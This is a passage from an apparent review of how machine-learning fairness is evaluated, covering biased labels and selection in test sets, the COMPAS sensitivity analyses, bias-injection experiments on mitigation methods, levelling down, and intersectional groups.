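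*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* concludes that balanced tests can make methods look fairer than they would be in practice, and recommends natural proportions for methods meant for real use. On natural test sets, conventional mitigation methods had an average statistical parity difference (SPD) 48% lower than the language-model methods, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Natural proportions are the right choice for measuring SPD, because a bank that wants to know how its approval rates will differ between groups needs to test on the mix of applicants it will see. But for comparing error rates when labels are scarce, a balanced set is better because it includes enough people from the rarest combination of group and outcome.

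Balancing a test set can undo selection bias if the labels are correct and the groups really have equal base rates, but it doesn't reduce bias in general. When the bank's files omitted 25 of the 50 creditworthy members of Group B, a perfectly accurate model had an SPD of 0.17. On a balanced sample from those files, the same model would approve half of each group, and the false gap would disappear.

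If the labels are wrong, balancing can create a gap in approval rates. When the bank recorded 20 creditworthy members of Group B as bad risks, the truthful model had an SPD of zero on the full records. Those 20 people made up two sevenths of the group's 70 recorded bad risks. In a balanced sample, the model would therefore approve all the recorded good risks in Group B and two sevenths of the recorded bad ones, or 64% of the group. It would approve 50% of Group A, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that it favoured Group B.

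### How wrong the labels would have to be

When better labels aren't available, researchers can run a sensitivity analysis, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* does for COMPAS. Fogliato and colleagues use the term "hidden recidivists" for people who reoffended without being caught. To simplify the calculation, they assume that police made no false arrests and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. The number of hidden recidivists among white defendants then represents how much more often police miss white reoffenders.

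In ProPublica's data, police rearrested about 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants. Suppose the true rate of reoffending was 51% for both groups. Out of every 1,000 white defendants, police would have caught 390 reoffenders and missed 120. The effect of these missed cases on the error rates depends on how COMPAS had rated those 120 people.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
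|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
| White, if COMPAS rated all 120 high risk | 4% | 37% |
| White, if COMPAS rated all 120 low risk | 29% | 60% |
| White, if COMPAS rated them like the reoffenders police caught | 16% | 48% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% |

Under every assumption in the table, COMPAS wrongly rates Black defendants as high risk more often, and wrongly rates white defendants as low risk more often. These gaps remain even though the groups here reoffend equally often, which counts against a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates only reflect different rates of reoffending.

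Fogliato and colleagues also prove that label error of this kind can't have exaggerated both gaps. The true gap in false negative rates is smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS rated more than 52% of the hidden recidivists as high risk, whereas the true gap in false positive rates is smaller only if it rated fewer than 23% of them as high risk. Barenstein found that the rearrest rates in ProPublica's file are too high, so these percentages are less reliable than the reasoning.

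Other findings about COMPAS are more fragile. Its defenders argued that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested. If the hidden recidivists made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail one test of calibration as a predictor of reoffending, depending on their scores. If they made up 7%, which would mean police had missed about 15% of white reoffenders, it could fail whatever their scores. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make COMPAS fail, but only if they all scored 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited the hidden share to a tenth of the reoffenders at each score, 30 were needed.

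The same method can cast doubt on a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from the Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. The data listed 13,552 white reoffenders. If police had missed another 1,001, or 6.9% of the combined total, the tool could have been calibrated. An undercount of this size is plausible for some crimes. The researchers cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

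These thresholds describe the most favourable or least favourable pattern of errors, so they show that a conclusion could be wrong, not that it probably is. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) criticises the approach for still relying on a few benchmark datasets, which don't represent many types and levels of label error. This is a good reason not to generalise from COMPAS, but a bank or court can still run the analysis on its own records.

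A bigger practical problem is that the range of possible answers can be too wide to be useful. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is 0.69 on the recorded labels. With 120 hidden recidivists per 1,000 people, it could be anywhere from 0.51 (close to guessing) to 0.84. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about whom police miss, for instance that they miss reoffenders at random within each racial group. Surveys that ask people about their own offending could help show whether that assumption is reasonable.

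## Testing mitigation methods against known kinds of bias

Few datasets have both biased and less biased labels for the same people, but researchers can create such a pair through bias injection. They take a dataset they are willing to treat as correct, add a known bias to the training data and keep the original version for testing. They can then see whether a mitigation method corrects for the added bias.

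### How bias injection works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline dataset to represent the fair world.
2. Split it into training and test data.
3. Distort the training data in one specified way, for example by switching labels or removing people.
4. Train one model normally and another with the mitigation method, and score both on the original test data. A third model, trained on the original data, shows what was achievable without the bias.
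5. Repeat with other strengths and kinds of bias, and with other random splits.

Researchers can also distort a copy of the test data in the same way to see what they would have concluded from the usual protocol.

The details of the distortion matter. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, switched positive labels to negative at random within the disadvantaged group. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, instead lowered the score behind the label:

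distorted score = score − β · A · scale + noise

A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, β is the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the range of the scores. If school grades run from 0 to 20 and boys are the disadvantaged group, a β of 0.3 takes three points off every boy's grade. With a pass mark of 10, a boy with 12 points fails, while a boy with 17 still passes. The errors mainly affect boys who only just passed, so a model can partly learn the errors from other features, which it couldn't do if they were random.

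### When removing group information helps

The futility proof rules out a benefit from fair representation learning only when the training and test data have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues used bias injection to test the remaining case, with biased training data and a less biased test set. They paired five medical image datasets with the sensitive attributes recorded in each, which gave eleven pairs. For each pair, they made three distorted versions of the data by changing half of the positive cases in one group:

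- For a presentation disparity, they blurred the images.
- For a prevalence disparity, they deleted the patients.
- For an annotation disparity, they relabelled the patients as healthy.

The affected groups were women, non-white patients, older patients and people with darker skin. Jones and colleagues compared ordinary training with two versions of fair representation learning. In the main version, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first network learns features that make this prediction fail. The other version removes group information only among patients with the same label. The comparison took 660 training runs (11 pairs × 4 versions of the data × 3 methods × 5 random seeds).

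On the undistorted data, fair representation learning was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate for both groups in all eleven pairs, as the proof predicts. Accuracy fell most where subgroup separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when group information is hard to extract, it may be entangled with the signs of disease, so removing it damages those signs too.

With distorted training data, the method helped only when the images of one group were blurred and the groups were easy to tell apart, in which case it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group. A likely reason is that if half of the ill women have blurred images, a model can learn that a sharp image of a woman suggests good health. This rule fails on a test set where every image is sharp, but a model can't apply it without recognising which images show women.

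Deleting half of the ill women from the data, by contrast, makes illness itself a clue that the patient is a man, so a method that removes every clue to sex must also weaken the signs of illness. This doesn't explain why the method also gave little benefit when the labels were wrong. Hiding the group should sometimes help in that case, because the model can no longer learn a separate, mistaken rule for the mislabelled group. Jones and colleagues call for more theory on how separability and the type of bias interact.

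The version that removes information only within each label showed the same trends. But as in the earlier experiment on separability, the type of image could explain part of the pattern. Jones and colleagues also used almost identical training settings for every dataset, which may have suited some better than others. The experiments are good evidence against using the method by default, but weaker evidence about when it works.

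### How each bias distorts each metric

Legast and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on student records. They chose baselines in which male and female students passed at similar rates and treated male students as the disadvantaged group.

| Baseline | Students | Share male | Gap in pass rates | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (a school course in Portuguese) | 649 | 41% | 0.057 | 85% |
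| StudentBalanced (the same, with some successful girls removed) | 532 | 50% | 0 | 81% |
| OULADstem (a science and technology course at an online university) | 7,040 | 82% | 0.025 | 48% |
| OULADsocial (a social science course at the same university) | 7,632 | 12% | 0.026 | 49% |

The four baselines come from only two sources. Legast and colleagues added label bias or one of three kinds of selection bias to each baseline, at strengths from 0 to at least 0.9. Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their scores. Self-selection mainly removes low scorers from that group, as when women apply for a job in a male-dominated field only if they are highly qualified. Malicious selection removes successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group, as someone might do to make the groups look different.

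Every model was scored on both the original test data and a distorted copy. The metrics were accuracy, statistical parity difference (SPD), equalized odds difference and two measures of fairness between individuals. Consistency measures how often a model gives the same prediction to people with similar features. The generalized entropy index measures how unequally a model distributes benefits. An undeserved pass counts as a benefit of 2, a correct prediction as 1 and an undeserved fail as 0.

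| Metric | Wrong labels in the test data | People missing from the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | distorted | distorted |
| SPD | unaffected | distorted |
| Equalized odds difference | distorted | slightly distorted |
| Consistency | unaffected | slightly distorted |
| Generalized entropy index | distorted, always understating unfairness | distorted |

Wrong labels caused the largest distortions, but only in metrics that use recorded outcomes. The effect of missing people on SPD depends on who is missing. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has 50 creditworthy and 50 uncreditworthy applicants in each group, and its model approves exactly the creditworthy ones. If 25 of Group B's uncreditworthy applicants do not apply, the model approves 50% of Group A and 67% of Group B, so it appears to favour Group B. If someone instead removes 25 creditworthy members of Group B and 25 uncreditworthy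 members of Group A, the same model approves 67% of Group A and 33% of Group B, so it appears to favour Group A.

These distortions changed which methods looked best. With label bias in OULADstem, the two best methods on the original test data looked poor on the distorted data, for both accuracy and equalized odds. Both were versions of reject option classification, which changes a model's least confident predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Relabelling, hiding the sensitive attribute, and adjusting predictions to equalize error rates all looked good on the distorted data but were much less accurate on the original data.

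Malicious selection in OULADstem had a similar effect. Reweighing, hiding the sensitive attribute and two versions of reject option classification improved both accuracy and fairness on the original data. On the distorted data, they appeared to lose accuracy without reducing the SPD. Relabelling and the version of reject option classification that targets SPD brought the distorted SPD closer to zero, but did so by treating the advantaged group unfairly.

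Legast and colleagues reject the shortcut of preferring methods that look bad on the biased test set instead of testing them on the better one. The relationships between results on the two sets were not reliable enough to infer how a model really behaves, and a method can also look bad on the biased set because it is bad.

### Matching the method to the bias

The table summarises how the eight methods performed on the original test data, excluding the most extreme levels of bias. "Close to baseline" means close to the results of a model trained without the bias.

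| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | helped | close to baseline | close to baseline |
| Relabelling | helped | added serious unfairness | added serious unfairness |
| Hiding the sensitive attribute | helped | close to baseline | close to baseline |
| Equalized odds post-processing | no overall benefit | no overall benefit | no overall benefit |
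| Calibrated equalized odds | no overall benefit | added serious unfairness | added serious unfairness |
| Reject option, targeting SPD | close to baseline | added serious unfairness | added serious unfairness |
| Reject option, targeting equal opportunity | mixed | mixed | added serious unfairness |
| Reject option, targeting average odds | mixed | mixed | no overall benefit |

Reweighing suits selection bias because it reverses the change in proportions. Each person's weight is

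weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) / share of people with both

Here is the calculation for the bank after malicious selection.

| | People left | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, creditworthy | 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Group A, not creditworthy | 25 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Group B, creditworthy | 25 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Group B, not creditworthy | 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |

The four combinations are equal again, as before the selection, and every label is still correct. Reweighing doesn't always restore the original data exactly. After the self-selection in the earlier example, it would give both groups a creditworthy share of 57% instead of the original 50%.

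Relabelling changes outcomes to reach the same equal rates. After the malicious selection, it would switch about 12 of Group B's bad risks to good and about 12 of Group A's good risks to bad. All of those labels were correct, so the method adds label bias to data that had none. The problem is worse under self-selection, because Group B already looks better than Group A. Legast and colleagues note that relabelling and reject option classification only make changes in favour of the group they treat as disadvantaged, so they can only preserve or widen that gap.

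When the labels are wrong, changing the model's decisions makes more sense, and statistical parity difference (SPD) is a sound target because wrong labels do not distort it. But reject option classification lowered accuracy on StudentBalanced when the label bias was weak.

Hiding the sensitive attribute worked well partly because gender had almost no relation to the outcome in the baselines. Legast and colleagues expect worse results when other features reveal the group. The size of the mislabelled group also matters. Suppose certain features indicate that a student will pass, but 70% of men with those features are wrongly recorded as failing. In OULADstem, where 82% of students are men, the recorded pass rate for students with these features is 43%, so a model that ignores gender predicts that they will all fail. In OULADsocial, the rate is 92%, so the model correctly predicts that both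 men and women will pass.

Earlier work partly supports the result for reweighing. Sharma and colleagues tested methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and synthetic data, with 100 combinations of missing people and ten levels of label bias. Many methods became less fair and less accurate as the bias grew, and an ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than several of them. Reweighing, an adaptive version of it and a method called exponentiated gradient stayed stable. Sharma and colleagues also prove that after people have gone missing in this way, the reweighed loss on the biased data stays within fixed limits of the true loss:

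(α²/4) · true loss ≤ reweighed loss ≤ (4/α) · true loss

Here α is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome in the original data, divided by the size of the largest. Even when all four combinations are the same size, the reweighed loss can be anywhere from a quarter of the true loss to four times as large. If α is 0.1, the limits are 1/400 and 40. The theorem shows that the damage is bounded, but the bounds are too wide to predict how well a model will perform. A model with stable results may also still be unfair, because the test data in four of the five datasets has its own biases.

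Wick and colleagues, by contrast, found that reweighing overcompensated under selection bias. They had also mislabelled people in the same data, which may explain the difference. Reweighing treats recorded labels as correct, so some of the people it gives less weight as bad risks would actually have been good risks.

### When selection bias does little harm

It helps to check whether a bias has harmed the model before choosing a mitigation method. Legast and colleagues also trained models on the distorted data without mitigation. Label bias greatly reduced accuracy and fairness, but random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. Self-selection and malicious selection did little harm in the two large datasets, except when the bias was extremely strong.

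But when the researchers removed the most informative features, keeping only 9 of 17, the models relied more on gender and became less fair. The odds formula from Favier and colleagues shows why good features protect against selection bias. Removing half of a group's successful members halves the odds of success for everyone in that group. For a student whose features imply a 95% chance of passing, the chance falls to about 90% and the model still predicts a pass, but for a student with a 60% chance, it falls to 43% and the model predicts a fail.

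On these reduced datasets, models trained without any men did at least as well overall as models trained on the unbiased data, even though the test set included men. This somewhat supports Ceccon and colleagues' suggestion to reserve scarce data about disadvantaged groups for testing, provided that the remaining data are plentiful and the same features predict success in both groups. Leaving out boys worked less well on the small school datasets.

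### Choosing which groups to balance

Many mitigation methods also require the user to specify which groups to protect. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious choice, the groups between which performance differs, can fail. Its experiment is based on a real chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Researchers then discovered that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images. Once they balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

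Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in four datasets. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading shortcut was a pacemaker. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of the training images from one sex and 80% of those from the other, but it did not predict the answer in the test set. A model trained in the ordinary way was 90% accurate on data with the shortcut and 66% on data without it. The other datasets contained handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, each with a shortcut and a second attribute in place of sex.

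The researchers then applied four mitigation methods with up to 15 ways of dividing people into groups, training 306 models in total. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets for two of the methods. One draws equally from every group, and the other gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. The last two columns compare groups defined by the second attribute.

| Groups used for mitigation | Distance from unbiased data | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Accuracy gap |
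|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.527 | 71% | 6 points |
| Second attribute, such as sex | 0.527 | 69% | 7 points |
| Shortcut and label | 0.113 | 78% | 3 points |
| Shortcut, label and second attribute | 0 | 79% | 2 points |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69% | 8 points |

Balancing the data by pacemaker and disease therefore helped the worse-off sex most, while balancing by sex did not help. The differences in accuracy are well above the variation between runs, about two points. The differences in the gap are less certain, because the gap varied by two to five points.

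The distance column contains Alloula and colleagues' explanation. Label, shortcut and second attribute form eight combinations, each of which makes up an eighth of the test data. The distance is

distance = sum over the eight combinations of ⅛ · ln(⅛ / share of the training data)

Alloula and colleagues write this measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order, but the order here reproduces their figures. In the training data, the shares range from 1.25% to 23.75%, which gives a distance of 0.527. The data is already half men and half women, so balancing by sex changes nothing. Balancing by pacemaker and disease gives the misleading cases less weight and reduces the distance to 0.113. The distance doesn't reach zero because the shortcut was stronger for one sex, and the new weights leave a link between sex and disease.

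Smaller distances correlated with better performance on the test set, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. However, almost all the groupings have a distance of either 0.527 or about 0.11, so the correlations mainly confirm that groupings that include both the shortcut and the label work better than those that don't.

The methods still helped when information about groups was imperfect. Dividing the useful groups more finely made no significant difference. When Alloula and colleagues assigned up to half of the people to the wrong groups, the two methods in the table did worse but still beat ordinary training. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but researchers still have to choose between versions of the model. When they chose without group labels, the method improved on ordinary training only for the digits.

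Alloula and colleagues recommend investigating why a model does badly for a group before trying to correct it. They advise against mitigation if nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the cause. They acknowledge that researchers often don't have the necessary records outside experiments like theirs. For example, a hospital that had never recorded which patients had chest drains could not have used that attribute to balance its data.

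### Is injected bias realistic?

Real bias is usually messier than injected bias. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures one difference, which is how much of a dataset the bias affects. In the paper's terms, a feature's bias is strong if outcomes for people with that feature differ greatly from outcomes overall. The prevalence of bias is the share of the dataset with at least one feature whose bias exceeds a chosen strength. Prevalence was 1 in the standard benchmarks examined, meaning that everyone had such a feature. It was 0.08 in the image collection COCO, where skateboards are associated with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS.

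A feature much rarer than the disease can be a strong clue only when it is present. Suppose half of all patients are ill and 5% have pacemakers. Even if everyone with a pacemaker is ill, 47% of the others are ill too, so the absence of a pacemaker is almost useless for predicting illness. Presence and absence can both be strong clues only if pacemakers are about as common as the disease. Kuang and colleagues found that existing methods for removing unlabelled shortcuts relied on both being strong clues, which is an artificial pattern, and failed on more realistic data.

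The experiments by Alloula and colleagues have the same weakness. Their shortcut is present in half of the images, and its presence and absence are equally informative. Its strength on Kuang and colleagues' measure is 0.41, or 0.18 in a weaker version that Alloula and colleagues tried with digits. Both values are above the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS, so the prevalence is 1 in both versions. The argument about distance should still apply to rarer shortcuts, but choosing the right groups could help much less.

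Most of these researchers accept the general criticism. Jones and colleagues write that neither synthetic data nor injected bias is likely to capture the full complexity of real bias. Sharma and colleagues say they can't hope to recreate real situations, but that their results can still show which methods are unstable. Legast and colleagues call for tests with several biases at once. *FairSelect* (2026) widens the range of tests with synthetic clinical datasets, each designed around a particular problem, such as measurements shifted for one group.

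These replies justify using injection to reject methods. If relabelling harms a model when the only problem is that people are missing from the data, there is little reason to trust it when the data have other problems too. But success in an experiment is not enough reason to choose a method for a hospital. The hospital would also need evidence that its own data have the same kind of bias and, as the two types of targeted selection show, that the bias runs in the same direction.

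### What the choice of baseline builds in

An injection study also depends on the data that researchers treat as correct. Legast and colleagues assume that their baselines represent the population fairly and that every student received the grade they deserved. Similar pass rates don't prove this, because errors can affect both groups equally or cancel out. Jones and colleagues treat their original medical datasets as unbiased, although software extracted many chest X-ray labels from written reports. If those labels already contained errors that depended on the group, a method that corrected them would score worse on the test set, and the results would understate its benefit.

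Legast and colleagues reply that an imperfect baseline still allows a valid comparison between a dataset and a distorted copy of it. This is true for testing whether a method reverses the added distortion. But differences already in the data can interact with the new ones. Randomly removing boys did more harm in the Student data than in StudentBalanced, where the original pass rates were equal.

The choice of baseline matters most for the claim that fairness and accuracy do not conflict. Several methods improved both on the original test data, and Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off under their assumptions. But they selected baselines with nearly equal pass rates, so a perfectly accurate model would also have an SPD close to zero. The experiment therefore could not have found the conflict shown by Zhao and Gordon's theorem, which is that when pass rates are unequal,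 any model that passes both groups equally often must make mistakes.

Legast and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing, as Wick and colleagues did, that people use mitigation because they believe bias has distorted the data. This is a good reply to someone who shares that belief, but not to someone who thinks the recorded difference between the groups is real.

Their result is still informative, because equal pass rates in the baseline don't guarantee that a method will improve both fairness and accuracy. In the few cases where equalized odds post-processing made the groups more equal, it usually reduced accuracy, even on the original test data. Similarly, in the synthetic tests in *ProbLog4Fairness*, existing methods generally achieved fairness but only limited accuracy on unbiased data. Repeating the student experiments on baselines with unequal pass rates would show how much of the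 agreement between fairness and accuracy comes from the methods and how much from the choice of data.

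## Choosing metrics and looking behind the single number

Suppose a hospital's model detects a disease in 90% of ill patients in Group A and 80% in Group B. A mitigation method changes both rates to 78%, so the equal opportunity difference falls from 0.10 to zero. With 1,000 ill patients in each group, the new model misses 120 more in Group A and 20 more in Group B. Someone who reads only the gap would overlook these losses even with a perfect test set, because the gap measures how far apart the rates are and not how high they are.

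### Levelling down

This outcome, levelling down, seems to be common in image classification. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing mitigation methods on networks that recognise features such as eyeglasses in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Averaged over 13 features, each of these methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the sex for which the network without mitigation was already less accurate.

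Zietlow and colleagues argue that a large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a method has almost no gap between groups to correct on those images. The gap appears on new images, because the network generalises less well to one group. Anything that makes the network worse overall can narrow that gap, as random guessing would. The researchers suggest that some methods do this by accident, for example by adding unsuitable synthetic images.

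On tabular data, methods more often help one group at the other's expense, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call a zero-sum trade-off in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight methods to 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and model type. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 55% of the 256 tests and fell significantly in 4%. The advantaged group's rate fell significantly in 51% and rose significantly in 7%.

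But approving more people at random would also raise a group's true positive rate, so a higher rate doesn't show that a model has become better at judging that group. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the true positive and true negative rates. The average changes that Chen and colleagues report imply the following, in percentage points.

| Method | Advantaged: TPR | Advantaged: FPR | Advantaged: balanced accuracy | Disadvantaged: TPR | Disadvantaged: FPR | Disadvantaged: balanced accuracy |
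|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −5.8 | −4.3 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Fair-SMOTE (adds synthetic records and removes suspect labels) | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 | +8.1 | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −4.3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +5.7 | −1.6 |

All three methods moved benefits from one group to the other when measured by true positive rates, but equalized odds post-processing made the model worse for both groups when measured by balanced accuracy. Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit because the positive outcome is the one people want. That is reasonable for a job interview, but less so for a loan the borrower can't repay.

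Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a larger loss with a similar method on US census data. Setting separate thresholds to equalize the odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which this method is designed to maximise, fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Under equalized odds, the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how well the model can perform for any group.

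Levelling down also happens outside experiments. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement about who sees ads for opportunities. The system improved the metrics specified in the settlement, but it also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw them. The metrics did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

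### Why methods take from the better-off group

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why levelling down can naturally result from asking for equality and accuracy together. Equal approval rates could mean approving everyone, no one or any share in between. Developers usually choose the most accurate of these options, and changing the least certain decisions in both groups closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

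The original lending model approved 50 of 100 applicants in Group A and 35 of 100 in Group B. Suppose the next applicants in line in Group B have a 49%, 48%, 47% and so on chance of being creditworthy, and the last ones approved in Group A have a 51%, 52%, 53% and so on chance. Changing the first decision in either group lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.02, the next by 0.04 and the next by 0.06. Approving 15 more people in Group B would close the gap but lose 2.4 correct decisions on average. Approving eight more in Group B and refusing seven in Group A would also close it and lose only 1.3, so a method that maximises accuracy would do this. Seven people in Group A would lose their loans, and seven fewer people in Group B would gain one than under the first option.

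Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost, a milder result than on CelebA. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. For example, if a cancer screening model misses more cancers among Black patients, a developer can lower the threshold for them and catch more. Raising the threshold for white patients would narrow the gap further, but only by missing more of their cancers.

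The objection is weaker when resources are fixed. If the bank can make only 85 loans, every extra loan to Group B means one fewer for Group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking from one group can be justified in such cases, and that levelling down can even be a useful protest. Benton County in Oregon, for example, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled a dispute over same-sex marriage. The researchers complain that machine learning developers rarely give any such justification, and that readers can't tell one is needed from a report containing only the gap.

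### Judging by the worst-off group

An alternative is to judge a model by its performance for the group it serves worst. In the hospital example, performance for that group falls from 80% to 78%, so the method fails by this measure even though it closes the gap.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend this approach and give an example in which it ranks models differently from the gap. They trained networks on 10,000 CelebA images, with and without extra synthetic images. The extra images raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the equal opportunity difference grew from 0.23 to 0.25. The gains are tiny, and they reported each network at the point in training where its worst-group accuracy peaked. With 160,000 images and four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the feature, adding images for the weakest group raised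 worst-group accuracy much more, from 62% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

The choice of performance measure still matters when a model is judged by its worst group's score. A model that gives everyone a positive result has a perfect true positive rate in every group, so the worst group's true positive rate is easy to inflate. The worst group's score also doesn't show how much better the other groups do. Detection rates of 95% and 80% in two groups get the same score as 80% and 80%, so a hospital that cares about equality needs to see both groups' rates.

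Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain rate rather than requiring equal rates across groups. On the Adult dataset, as they raised the minimum share of positive predictions, the disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the advantaged group's, and then both rose together. They used the training data because results on new data would have been noisier, so the experiment shows how the constraint works better than it predicts performance on new data.

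Chen and colleagues similarly applied the newest of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group. This preserved the other group's benefits and kept overall performance about the same. The overall approval rate was 0.01 higher on average than when they applied the method to everyone, an increase that an organisation with a fixed budget might not be able to afford. Any organisation using this approach would also need to know each person's group and be legally allowed to use that information.

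### How many people the model selects

Goethals, Calders and Martens (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy-Fairness*, point out that mitigation methods can change how many people get a positive decision, which makes the methods' accuracy hard to compare. The table shows some of their results for the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In this dataset, 23.9% of people have high incomes. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

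| Method | Share predicted to have high incomes | Accuracy | SPD (absolute) | AUC among women | AUC among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.7% | 80.6% | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.5% | 76.6% | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 72.8% | 0.055 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Separate thresholds | 16.7% | 79.3% | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

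Learning Fair Representations, an early form of fair representation learning, scores well on the two usual metrics, nearly eliminating the SPD and losing only four points of accuracy. But it predicts a high income for only one person in 200, and a model that predicted a high income for no one would be about 76% accurate. Within each sex, it ranks people no better than random. Its overall AUC of 0.62 is above chance only because it includes comparisons between men and women. On a Dutch census dataset, the same method gave everyone a positive prediction.

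Most organisations can't let a mitigation method decide how many people they select. A bank has a lending budget, a university has a limited number of places and a health service can screen only so many patients. Goethals and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a method in two steps:

1. Measure how well it ranks people within each group, using the AUC.
2. Select the highest-ranked people from each group in numbers that satisfy both the fairness requirement and the available capacity.

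A university with room for 10% of its applicants could admit the top 10% of each group.

Comparing models at the same selection rate can reverse a judgement about a method. On the Dutch data, the Meta Fair Classifier appeared to reduce accuracy from 81% to 70%, but it gave positive predictions to only 20% of people, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. When Goethals and colleagues selected equal shares of men and women from both models' rankings, the Meta Fair Classifier was at least as accurate at every selection rate they tried. The apparent loss came from the threshold rather than from a worse ranking of individuals.

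Goethals and colleagues assume that the recorded labels are right, but comparisons within groups can survive some label bias. If errors are random among people with the same group and true outcome, then

recorded AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

where a is the share of the group's recorded positives that are really negative, and b is the share of its recorded negatives that are really positive. When the bank recorded 20 of Group B's 50 creditworthy members as bad risks, a was zero and b was 20/70. A model with a true AUC of 0.90 in Group B would appear to have 0.79, and one with 0.80 would appear to have 0.71. Both figures are too low, but the better model still comes first. This protection disappears if the errors follow a pattern that a model can copy.

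The AUC also doesn't measure what happens after scoring. The version of equalized odds post-processing that Goethals and colleagues tested reverses randomly chosen decisions within a group, so it can refuse a strong applicant and approve a weaker one. The scores don't change, so the AUC is the same as the ordinary model's, and a bank would have to examine the final decisions to notice the reversals.

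Their experiments used default settings and no tuning, so they are better evidence about how to compare methods than about which method is best.

### Combined groups

A model can look fair by race and fair by sex while treating one combination of the two badly. Suppose each combination in the table has 50 creditworthy applicants.

| Creditworthy applicants approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
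| Group A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Group B | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Both groups | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The equal opportunity difference is zero between Groups A and B and between men and women. But women in Group A and men in Group B have a 50% chance of approval, compared with 90% for everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018.

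Tomar measured how often narrowing a race or sex gap coincides with a worse result for combinations of race and sex. The tests applied several mitigation methods to four prediction tasks based on US census data from all 50 states. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, either the gap between combinations grew by at least a point or accuracy in the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point.

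Repeating ordinary training with a different random seed and sample produced the same pattern in 55.0% of comparable cases, so the 69.9% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Without the method that set equalized odds thresholds, the rate for mitigation was 46.9%, lower than the rate for reruns. The 69.9% also consists mostly of falls in accuracy, and the gap between combinations grew in only 13.7% of cases. Tomar's results are therefore stronger evidence that one method levels down than that mitigation usually harms combined groups.

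It still isn't safe to ignore combined groups, because an average over many tests can't rule out a serious problem in one model. New York City requires published audits of automated hiring tools to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but can leave the smallest groups unchecked.

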